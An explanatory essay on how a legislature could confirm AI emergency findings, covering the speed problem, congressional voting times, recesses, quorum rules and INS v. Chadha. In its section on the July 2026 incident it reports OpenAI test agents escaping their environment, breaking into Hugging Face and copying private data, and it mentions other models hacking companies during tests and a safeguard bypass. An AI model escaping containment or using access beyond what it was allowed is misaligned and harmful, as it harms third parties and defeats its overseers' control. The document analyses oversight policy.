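# Legislative confirmation of AI emergency findings and the speed problem

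## What it means for a legislature to confirm an AI emergency

Most governments have legal powers they can use only in an emergency. An emergency finding is an official determination that an emergency exists, and it makes those powers available. In proposals about AI, the power is usually to order a company to shut down a model. Confirmation is a vote by a legislature that keeps the finding and those powers in force. The vote is a check on officials, who can misuse emergency powers or keep them too long. However, an AI emergency may develop faster than a legislature can vote.

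On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats in the US Senate, declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Curi (2026), who saw the prepared remarks, reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* that the speech drew on warnings about human extinction from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The speech changed no law, and no vote followed. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only the President can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. The legal position would have been the same even if every senator had agreed with Sanders. The 1976 Act confers no emergency powers itself. Congress has written those powers into many other laws, and a presidential declaration makes them usable if the President names the ones he intends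 to use.

Sanders used "emergency" in a different sense, as a reason to legislate. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill he wants Congress to pass would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The summary describes a standing prohibition, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The ban would apply without anyone first finding that an emergency exists, so Congress would have no finding to confirm.

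### Detecting, finding, using, confirming

Public argument about AI emergencies tends to run together four acts that different people perform at different times.

With AI, the developer is often the one who detects that something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test, and two members of Congress announced a bill within days (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). When the failure happens inside a company's own systems, the government may know nothing until the company reports it, and any delay in reporting leaves less time for everything else.

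An emergency finding is an official's legal judgment that the detected facts meet a trigger, the condition in the statute that must hold before anyone can use the emergency powers. People can agree that an event happened but disagree about whether it meets the condition. In November 2026, outages and attacks disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of one another. Everybody could see the disruption, but the administration insisted, after an investigation by intelligence officials, that the incidents were unconnected (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). An official who holds that view has no reason to declare one large emergency, so even an alarmed legislature would have no finding to confirm.

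An emergency finding makes an order lawful, but someone still has to decide which model to stop, for how long, and whether slowing it down would be enough. A President could declare an emergency and issue no order for a month, or issue twenty in a day. A legislature that confirms the finding has therefore not necessarily approved any particular order. Whoever drafts the procedure has to specify whether the vote covers only the finding or also the orders issued under it. If it covers only the finding, members who accept that there is an emergency but think the shutdown order is reckless cannot vote to confirm the finding and reject the order.

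Confirmation is the legislature's own act, but members vote on facts that a company detected and officials interpreted, and perhaps on orders that companies have already obeyed. They will rarely have independent evidence. This is partly why several senators now want a permanent congressional committee on AI, which would already know the subject when a vote came.

### What kind of vote

In Congress, the form of a vote decides whether it has any legal force.

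A simple resolution passes one chamber and expresses that chamber's opinion or governs its internal business. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the President. A joint resolution, which for most purposes is the same as a bill, passes both chambers, goes to the President, and becomes law if he signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

The Constitution requires Congress to send a bill to the President before it can become law, a step called presentment. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or return it with objections. If he returns it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again. If he does nothing, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, in which case it dies. Presentment therefore gives the President a say in the outcome of an emergency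 procedure, and it can add more than a week after Congress has finished voting.

Congress long tried to avoid this with the legislative veto, a statutory provision that let one or both chambers, or a committee, cancel an executive action without passing a new law. The Supreme Court held the legislative veto unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, so a joint resolution is the safe form for any vote meant to change what the executive may do.

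The importance of the veto depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. Suppose a statute lets emergency powers continue until Congress passes a joint resolution to end them. The President who made the finding will presumably veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so he can keep his powers with the support of 34 senators.

Under default expiry, emergency powers end on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue them. The President, rather than Congress, then needs a joint resolution, and since he will sign it, the veto no longer matters. He needs a majority in both chambers, so either chamber can end the emergency by declining to act.

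Default expiry can let a minority of one chamber end emergency powers, a risk its supporters sometimes overlook. Ending debate in the Senate ordinarily takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could let the powers lapse during a real emergency without having to vote against the powers themselves. The usual remedy is a fast-track procedure, a set of statutory rules that limit committee time, debate and amendments so that the measure reaches a vote.

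### When the legislature can vote

A legislature can vote at four points, and the question before its members is different at each.

| Moment of the vote | What members decide | If they do not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before any emergency | Whether to let the executive act when stated conditions hold | The executive has only its existing powers |
| After a finding, before action | Whether to allow action on these facts | Nothing happens |
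| Soon after action | Whether to approve what the executive has done | Depends on the statute: the powers lapse or continue |
| At renewal | Whether the emergency still justifies the powers | Depends on the statute: the powers lapse or continue |

A legislature can vote before any emergency by passing a pre-authorization, a statute that lets the executive act when stated conditions hold. Members can take months to hear experts and amend the text, but they have to judge a description of an emergency without the facts of an actual one, and the real emergency may fit the description badly.

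A legislature has the most control when it must vote after the finding and before the action, because the executive cannot act without its consent. A report-and-wait rule gives it less control. The executive must notify Congress and wait a set period before acting. Congress can object during that period, but if it says nothing, the executive may act.

A vote soon after the executive acts is ratification if it approves that action. Members know more by then, but the model is already off and its customers have gone elsewhere. If no disaster has followed, supporters will credit the order, critics will say there was never any danger, and the evidence may not show who is right.

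A renewal vote comes weeks or months after the first order, so the legislature has time to investigate properly. By then, the question is usually whether the government should still hold the powers rather than whether the first order was right. Renewal is the easiest of the four votes to organize, but it comes too late to help against a harm that takes a day.

A statute can combine several of these votes. An obvious combination is to pre-authorize emergency powers for a few days, after which they expire unless the legislature has confirmed the emergency.

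### The speed problem

The speed problem concerns the two votes closest to the emergency. If the legislature must vote before action is taken, the vote may come too late to prevent the harm, but if it votes afterward, it may be too late to check the action.

Three lengths of time, all counted from the finding, decide whether a case falls into the dilemma: the time the legislature needs to vote, including any required presentment (*v*); the time until the harm is irreversible (*h*); and the time until the effects of the government's own action are irreversible (*r*). This assumes that an official who does not have to wait for a vote acts at once. Requiring a vote before action is safe only if *v* is shorter than *h* by enough time to carry out the order. A vote after action is a real check only if *v* is shorter than *r*. If *v* is longer than both *h* and *r*, the vote comes too late whether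 the statute requires it before or after action.

In a hypothetical case, a model has begun copying itself to outside servers, and in twelve hours nobody will be able to recall it. The legislature needs four days to vote, so requiring its approval first would delay the shutdown until too late. The law therefore lets an official order the shutdown at once, and the company complies. Within two days its largest customers have signed with a competitor. On the fourth day the legislature decides that the official misread the evidence and votes the order down, which lets the company switch the model back on but does not restore the lost contracts.

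Delay before the government acts hurts the people the AI system would harm, who could be very numerous. Delay in reviewing the action afterward hurts the company, those who depended on its model, and anyone with reason to fear a government that can shut down a business on its own authority. Much of the disagreement over emergency powers comes from people weighing the interests of these two groups differently, and no procedure will resolve that difference.

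A developer can turn off its own model without a finding, a statute or a vote, so voluntary shutdown will often be the fastest response available. Some people therefore think the first horn of the dilemma is less serious than this. House Speaker Mike Johnson took roughly this position in September 2026, saying of AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But a compulsory power is for cases in which the company refuses, disputes the danger, or fears losing ground to rivals if it stops alone, and in those cases the time limits apply in full.

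An official who knows that a vote is coming may act more carefully, even if the vote could never undo the order. But this effect depends on the official believing that the legislature might vote no.

A drafter can influence all three quantities. Fast-track rules shorten *v*. The choice of power changes *r*, because slowing a model down for 48 hours is much easier to reverse than deleting it. A mild order issued early may lengthen *h* by holding off the danger while members meet. The dilemma is worst where a statute offers only drastic powers and leaves the vote to ordinary procedure.

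### US law in December 2026

Congress has enacted no emergency statute for AI. It has a good many bills.

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, comes closest to an emergency power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns and require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their AI systems (Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill in mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill, the Sanders bill or a safety bill from the Republican Josh Hawley.

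Other proposals would produce information that could support a finding. A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control. A House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. The override lost the bill support among some safety advocates and Democrats. Roll Call reported that no bill had a critical mass of support in mid-September.

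The congressional calendar made it harder to pass AI legislation. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one about electricity costs. In December the kill switch bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors must reintroduce them in January 2027, as Sanders has said he will.

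Democrats won both chambers of the new Congress in November, and AI is an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two contenders, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate "is acting too slowly" on AI, and proposed a select committee (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan to move bipartisan AI bills and set up a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. In the House, Moran and two Democrats are starting a caucus on AI safety, and one of them, George Whitesides, says Congress must move as quickly as AI does.

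The President still has a role in this process. Donald Trump has called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. In 2027 the likelier problem, at least at first, is that Congress sees an emergency and the President does not, rather than the standard worry of an executive too eager to use emergency powers. A confirmation vote would not help in that case, because Congress would have no finding to confirm.

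Trump could also veto any bill that created a confirmation procedure. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could have up to 56 senators. Even if they did and all voted together, they would need four Republicans to end debate on such a bill. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House.

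## How much time an AI emergency leaves, and how fast Congress has voted

The speed problem depends on how long an AI emergency takes to do lasting harm and how long Congress takes to vote. Recent events allow a rough estimate of the time to lasting harm, and Congress's history allows a better estimate of its voting time.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's account comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This section counts time from 8 July, when the agents regained the internet access they used for the break-in.

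| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent first reaches the internet without permission | −43 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing | −3 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | 0 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 3 |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | 5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it, without knowing whose model was responsible | 8 |
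| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 11 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | 13 |
| 23 July | Representatives Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 15 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | 49 |

The count could fairly start on 26 May, which would mean 56 days passed before the public learned who was responsible. A team inside OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered. Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI in September that its security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing continued both times (Casar, 2026).

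Even if a statute had already let an official order a shutdown, nobody could have told officials which company to send the order to until 20 July, nine days after the break-in. Some officials may have known about the break-in by 16 July, because Hugging Face had told law enforcement by then. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. By 20 July Hugging Face had also ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The agents had already copied private data. Detecting the attack and identifying its source took up all the time in which an order could have helped, so even a legislature able to vote in an hour would have acted too late.

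This was a single, fairly mild incident. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers. In a worse case, the agents might still be active when the company found them, or the company might deny that they were its own. A government order would then matter a great deal. Earlier reporting would also help, and Moran introduced a bill in late June to make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. But OpenAI could not have reported this incident for most of July because it had not yet noticed it.

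The reported facts also kept changing after the disclosure. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. By September Casar was citing investigators' findings that some 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Members who voted in the first week would have known of a smaller incident, and would probably have been wrong about which model the public would soon be using.

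The bill was introduced just two days after the disclosure, but introducing a bill takes only one willing member. In August its sponsor, Lieu, said that Congress needed to finish the job "this year", a deadline still months away (Office of Rep. Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### A jump in capability over months

An emergency could also build up without a break-in. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If AI comes to do most of the work of building better AI, progress might speed up sharply, which forecasters call takeoff. An official might reasonably want to make an emergency finding based on such a rise in AI's share of the work, well before anyone had been hurt.

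Other measurements show the same trend, though less dramatically. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research. Claude matched or beat the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same article cites METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, as finding that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

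The length of a takeoff is much less certain. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, about nine months separate the first superhuman AI coder from superintelligence. The group's subsequent *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the nine months is an informed guess. Still, even this fairly alarming scenario leaves Congress more time than it took to pass any of the emergency laws discussed below.

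The harder problem is deciding when the emergency starts. Nothing obvious happened at Anthropic on any one day between February and August 2026. A statute with its trigger at 25 percent of research would have applied in August, but the public learned the figure only in September, from an Anthropic estimate based on ratings by its own models. A rival could dispute the method, and so could Anthropic if a shutdown depended on it. Members of Congress who wait for better evidence may leave themselves weeks to act instead of months.

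### Hours, weeks and months

This section sorts emergencies by *h*, the time between the finding and irreversible harm. The cutoffs, three days and two months, are somewhat arbitrary, but they roughly match how quickly Congress acts.

An emergency of hours is one in which the harm becomes irreversible within three days of the finding. The intrusion into Hugging Face moved at this pace. The agents broke in on a Saturday and had high-level access to several groups of servers on the Sunday. Counting from onset can overstate the time available to respond. Eleven days passed between the agents regaining internet access and OpenAI's alert, but nearly all of that time had passed before any official could have acted.

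An emergency of weeks leaves between three days and two months to act. The Office of Rep. Lieu reported that by early August 2026 models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during security tests. Each break-in was over quickly, but an official who saw them as signs of one continuing danger would have had some weeks to act before the next.

Anything longer is an emergency of months, such as the rise in Claude's share of research.

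The government's own action also needs an estimate of the time until its effects are irreversible (*r*). On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand, later complained that a Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. A share price can rise for many reasons and fall again, so this is weak evidence of lasting damage. But 18 days is a realistic length for a government suspension, and any vote meant to check such a suspension has to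 come sooner.

### Four fast votes

Congress has sometimes voted very fast. The times in the table run from the attacks in 1941 and 2001, from the Treasury's request for money in 2008, and from the President's declaration of a national emergency in 2020.

| Measure | Count starts | Both chambers had passed it | President signed | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war on Japan | 7 December 1941 | The next day | After about 27 hours | Senate 82–0, House 388–1 |
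| Authorization of force after the September 11 attacks | 11 September 2001 | After 3 days | After 7 days | Senate 98–0, House 420–1 |
| Bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | After 13 days | The same day | Senate 74–25, House 263–171 |
| Coronavirus relief act | 13 March 2020 | After 14 days | The same day | Senate 96–0, House by voice |

The attack on Pearl Harbor began at about 1:20 p.m. Washington time on a Sunday. Roosevelt addressed Congress at 12:30 p.m. on Monday, both chambers voted within about an hour, and he signed the declaration at 4:10 p.m. That is close to the fastest Congress can act. Congress also passed the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 in a single day, after the President had already closed the banks.

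In 2001 the President took longer to sign the Authorization for Use of Military Force than Congress had taken to write and pass it. A procedure that times only the two chambers would leave out more than half of the seven days it took to enact the authorization.

The House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, by 228 votes to 205, although the President and the leaders of both parties supported it. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 778 points that day. Two days later the Senate passed a version with new tax breaks and higher deposit insurance. The House passed that version on 3 October, with 58 more votes in favour than the first bill had received.

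The CARES Act, the 2020 relief law, was roughly 880 pages long. Senate Republicans introduced their version on 19 March, and Democrats blocked it on 22 and 23 March while the two sides negotiated its contents. The Senate passed the negotiated bill on 25 March with no votes against.

### What made them fast

In all four cases people with no special knowledge could recognize the harm. Members learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor from the radio and official reports, they saw the collapsed towers on television, and in 2020 their own colleagues were falling ill. The bank rescue is the best test, because the danger was at first a prediction by officials, much as it would be with AI. The House rejected the rescue while the harm was still a forecast and passed it after share prices had collapsed. The tax breaks also won some votes, so the fall in share prices does not fully explain the change, but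 the order of events gives reason to doubt that Congress would act quickly on a warning from experts.

The facts were also mostly beyond dispute. In 1941 nobody doubted who had attacked. In 2001 officials had suspects but no settled account, so Congress left the question to the President by authorizing force against those "he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks. This saved days of argument but gave him the most important decision. A Congress voting in the first week of an AI emergency would be tempted to do the same and let an official determine later which models were dangerous.

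Congressional leaders wanted a vote every time. No bill would have reached the floor without their support, though that support was not enough for the bank rescue.

In all four cases, Congress was giving the executive a power or money it wanted, which makes them less encouraging for a confirmation procedure. They show how fast Congress can approve a request. The President's allies would try to delay a vote to refuse him, and American history offers no comparably fast example of such a vote, though South Korea's parliament voted down martial law within hours in 2024. The list also includes only successes and omits emergencies in which Congress never voted, which may well be the larger group.

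In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, hardly any of these conditions held. Few people outside the two companies had seen any harm, and the President was calling the alarm a hoax. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but was unsure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution far enough along for a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that the parties would agree, Roll Call reported in mid-September.

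### The shortest route through the Senate

The House is usually faster than the Senate. Its majority can set the terms of debate and pass a bill within a day or two, and two-thirds of those voting can suspend the rules and pass it immediately.

The Senate can act just as fast by unanimous consent. Leaders ask every office in advance, and if no senator objects, the Senate can pass a joint resolution in minutes. Any senator can prevent this by objecting, without giving a reason, so a company facing a shutdown needs only one sympathetic senator to slow down a vote.

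After an objection, supporters need cloture, the procedure for ending debate. They ordinarily need it twice, first on the motion to take up the measure and then on the measure itself, because both are open to debate. The fastest schedule the rules allow is as follows.

1. Just before midnight on Monday, 16 senators file a cloture motion on the motion to take up the joint resolution.
2. The vote has to wait until the second day after filing, an hour after the Senate meets. The leader has the Senate meet just after midnight, and at about 1 a.m. on Wednesday 60 senators vote for cloture.
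3. Opponents may use up to 30 more hours. At about 7 a.m. on Thursday the Senate agrees by simple majority to take up the resolution, and supporters at once file a second cloture motion, on the resolution itself.
4. At about 1 a.m. on Saturday 60 senators vote for cloture again.
5. Opponents use another 30 hours. At about 7 a.m. on Sunday the Senate passes the resolution by simple majority.

This takes five days and seven hours, or nearly six days if supporters file on Monday morning rather than at midnight. The Senate does sometimes vote in the middle of the night, as it did on cloture for the health care bill shortly after 1 a.m. on 21 December 2009. The count assumes that the resolution is already on the Senate's calendar and that nobody amends it. Putting it on the calendar can take another day or two if no committee has reported it. A substitute text that needs its own cloture vote can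 add 30 hours, and if the chambers pass different versions, one chamber has to vote again.

The Senate's ordinary rules allow two shortcuts. Under a rule from 2013, if both party leaders and seven more senators from each party sign the first cloture motion, the Senate votes on it the next day and then takes up the measure without further debate. Leaders can also put the text into a bill that the Senate has already passed and the House has sent back with an amendment. The Senate can take up such a bill without debate, so one round of cloture is enough.

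| Route | What it needs | Shortest time in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | No senator objects | Minutes to hours |
| One round of cloture | 60 votes and a suitable bill already back from the House | 2 days 7 hours |
| Two rounds, with both leaders signing | 60 votes and at least seven more signers from each side | 3 days 7 hours |
| Two rounds, ordinary rules | 60 votes | 5 days 7 hours |

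A contested joint resolution takes about a week, including a day for the House and some hours to prepare the final text and get it signed.

### When the House has gone home

These times assume that Congress is in session. In early September 2026, current and former Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill off humanity within a decade. A few days later, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter urging Speaker Johnson to bring the House back at once and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. Members of both parties had suggested something similar, according to Solender (2026), in *Scoop*.

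Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that Liccardo sent the letter on 16 September with 107 Democratic signatures. Johnson signaled that day that the recess would go ahead, and the House left the same day, with members due back 54 days later, on 9 November. If the length of task AI can handle kept doubling every four months, it grew by more than a third over those 54 days.

Johnson had shortened the final week by canceling Thursday's votes (CBS News, *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, a senior Republican had insisted, "We're not leaving early" (Semafor, *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work*, 2026). *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability* (Shutt, 2026) notes that Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, could have forced a vote on impeaching the defense secretary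 on the canceled Thursday. A member's right to force a vote is of little use if the Speaker can cancel votes before the member uses it.

The House is out of session on most days. By Shutt's count, it had met on 72 of the year's first 259 days when it left, so a finding made on a random day had a little better than one chance in four of reaching a sitting House. The two chambers also keep different calendars. On 3 September the House met and the Senate did not, according to the Congressional Record (2026). A week before the House left, the Senate still had three weeks of work planned, according to Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026).

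Congressional leaders can end a recess quickly by calling members back, and the Constitution lets the President convene both chambers on "extraordinary Occasions". In March 2005 leaders interrupted the Easter recess for a bill about the medical care of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman. The Senate passed it on a Sunday afternoon with three senators present, the House passed it after midnight, and the President signed it within the hour. A recess therefore delays a vote by perhaps a day or two if leaders want one, and by 54 days if they do not. Not all requests to cancel a recess concern AI. The *Cancel House Recess Letter* (2026) asked Johnson to keep the House in session in March, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

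A longer session probably would not have produced an AI law in September, because no bill had enough support and House Republicans expected to deal only with bills they had to pass. The dispute is better evidence of who controls the calendar than of what Congress would have done with more time.

### Too few members to vote

The Constitution requires a majority of each chamber to be present to do business, which means 218 members of a full House and 51 senators. Both chambers usually assume that a majority is present until somebody challenges it. In March 2020 Massie announced that he would challenge it, and enough members drove and flew back to Washington during an epidemic to form a majority and pass the relief act.

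The Senate had more trouble. On 22 March illness or quarantine kept five Republicans away, and the first cloture vote on the relief act ended 47–47. Cloture needs the votes of three-fifths of all sitting senators, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The House allowed proxy voting from May 2020 until January 2023, but the Senate has never allowed remote votes on the floor. An AI emergency that disrupts air travel, as the November 2026 outages at the Federal Aviation Administration might have done, could therefore keep senators from voting.

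Both chambers count the majority they need to do business from living members, so deaths lower the number needed, but injuries that keep members away do not. Since 2005 the House, unlike the Senate, has had a rule that lets the members able to attend after a catastrophe act as a full House. They can do so only after calls for the missing members have run for more than 72 hours and then, following an official report, for more than another 24. The first vote under the rule would therefore come more than four days after the calls began.

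Replacing members of Congress who have died takes even longer. Governors in most states can appoint a senator immediately, but only an election can fill a House seat. When more than 100 House seats are vacant, federal law gives states 49 days to hold those elections, and an emergency lasting hours or weeks would be over by then.

### Evidence that members cannot see

Legislators can be present and still lack the facts they need to vote. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were asking the company for a briefing. On 10 August, Casar and 28 colleagues sent it 23 questions, including basic ones such as when the agents had reached the internet and when OpenAI had first learned of it (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI published those dates on 26 August, 36 days after its disclosure.

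Casar was not satisfied. He wrote on 2 September that OpenAI had not released its logs and had given outside investigators only six days of supervised access, to material from 26 June to 13 July. He also could not get an answer on whether it had told any government agency about the incident. He set a new deadline of 15 September, the day before the House left.

House Democrats also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but as the minority they needed Johnson to arrange it, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas themselves. A subpoena works quickly only if the recipient cooperates. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

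Johnson drew a different conclusion from the same lack of information. He said Congress could not yet write an AI law because "we don't have the latest information" and its members are not inside the leading labs. He was right about the facts, but he used them to argue for letting companies regulate themselves, when they are a reason to make companies hand over information.

Officials can hold back evidence too. Six days after the June export controls, members of both parties were still asking the administration why it had imposed them (Duncan 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). Senators later called the process a "black-box". Even when members of Congress have access to the evidence, they may not know what they are voting on. They can read classified material without a security clearance, but they must usually do so in a secure room, and most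 of their staff cannot go with them. Before the vote on the Iraq war in October 2002, they had about ten days to read the classified intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary.

A statute that sets a deadline for the vote therefore also needs an earlier deadline for submitting the evidence, and that deadline has to bind both the company and the official.

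### Voting times against the three kinds of emergency

The last table shows whether Congress could vote before the harm became irreversible. Every column except the last assumes that both chambers are sitting, members have the evidence, and the President signs promptly. For a vote after the government has acted, the limit is *r* instead. If Congress had voted within a week on a suspension like the 18-day one in June, it could have cancelled much of it. At the pace of 2008 or 2020, the vote would have come in the suspension's last few days.

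| Kind of emergency | Within about a day (1941, or unanimous consent) | About a week (2001, or two rounds of cloture) | About two weeks (2008 and 2020) | After a 54-day recess (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours: up to 3 days | In time only for the slower cases | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Weeks: 3 days to 2 months | In time | In time, except for the shortest cases | In time for the longer cases | Too late for nearly all |
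| Months: over 2 months | In time | In time | In time | In time only if members vote soon after they return |

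## Choosing a form of vote that is lawful after INS v. Chadha

A contested joint resolution takes Congress about a week, and the President may then hold it for ten days, not counting Sundays. A drafter who wants a faster procedure will want to leave out the President, let one chamber decide alone, or give the decision to a small committee that can meet within the hour. Congress wrote all three kinds of provision into law for fifty years. In 1983 the Supreme Court's decision in INS v. Chadha made those provisions unenforceable, so a confirmation procedure now has to use a form of vote that the decision still allows.

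### The vote against Jagdish Chadha

Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport, stayed in the United States after his visa expired in 1972. The government could deport him, but the immigration statute let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of someone of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. An immigration judge, acting for the Attorney General, suspended Chadha's deportation in June 1974. The Attorney General had to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could cancel it with a simple resolution.

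The House vote in Chadha's case is a cautionary example for anyone designing a fast vote. Congress had the report on the suspended deportations for about a year and a half. On 16 December 1975, three days before the time to object ran out, the House cancelled the suspensions for Chadha and five others from a list of 340. Members had no printed text, held no debate and took no recorded vote. They relied on a subcommittee chairman's statement that the six did not meet the hardship test.

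In *INS v. Chadha*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Chadha, and six of the seven agreed on the reasoning. They began with the text of the Constitution, which requires a bill to pass both chambers (bicameralism) and then go to the President. Any "Order, Resolution, or Vote" that needs the agreement of both chambers must also go to the President. The drafters added those words in 1787 because James Madison feared that Congress would avoid the veto by calling a bill something else.

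To decide whether the House's resolution was lawmaking, the Court asked whether it was meant to change the legal position of people outside Congress and had done so. The resolution met both conditions, because Chadha could stay in the country before it passed and the Attorney General had to deport him afterward. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in a few cases, as when the House impeaches an official or the Senate approves a treaty, but it lists those cases expressly and this was not among them. The House had therefore made law without the Senate or the President.

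A vote to cancel an AI shutdown order would fail this test, because it would change what the company may do and what officials may enforce. By the same reasoning, a concurrent resolution could not extend an order that would otherwise lapse, because it would impose a duty on a company that was about to be free of it. Calling the vote a confirmation instead of a veto makes no difference. The President's signature on the original statute doesn't help either, because the Court held that signing an unconstitutional provision does not make it valid.

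Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court. He thought it had applied legal criteria to six named people without giving them a hearing or a lawyer, and he would not have ruled on other kinds of legislative veto. His concern applies more to a vote on an AI shutdown order that names a company than to a vote on a general finding that an emergency exists. Members who vote to keep one company's model switched off come close to passing judgment on that company.

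A company might argue that even a joint resolution shutting down its model was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes named persons without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The company might well lose, since a safety measure is not obviously a punishment. But a drafter can avoid most of this dispute by having Congress vote on the finding and the powers, and leaving the official to issue the order against the company. Congress would then control the order only through any limits the resolution set on the kinds of order an official may issue.

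Justice Byron White dissented, counting nearly 200 statutory provisions that the ruling would invalidate, including the one that let Congress end a national emergency by concurrent resolution. He also argued that Chadha was deportable from the moment he overstayed, and that only the agreement of the Attorney General, the House and the Senate could change that. In his view, a chamber that objected left the law unchanged, just as if it had voted down a private bill (a law for one person's benefit) letting Chadha stay. The majority answered that Congress cannot enact a proposal by keeping silent. White's question about the legal starting point has returned in the modern dispute over required approval.

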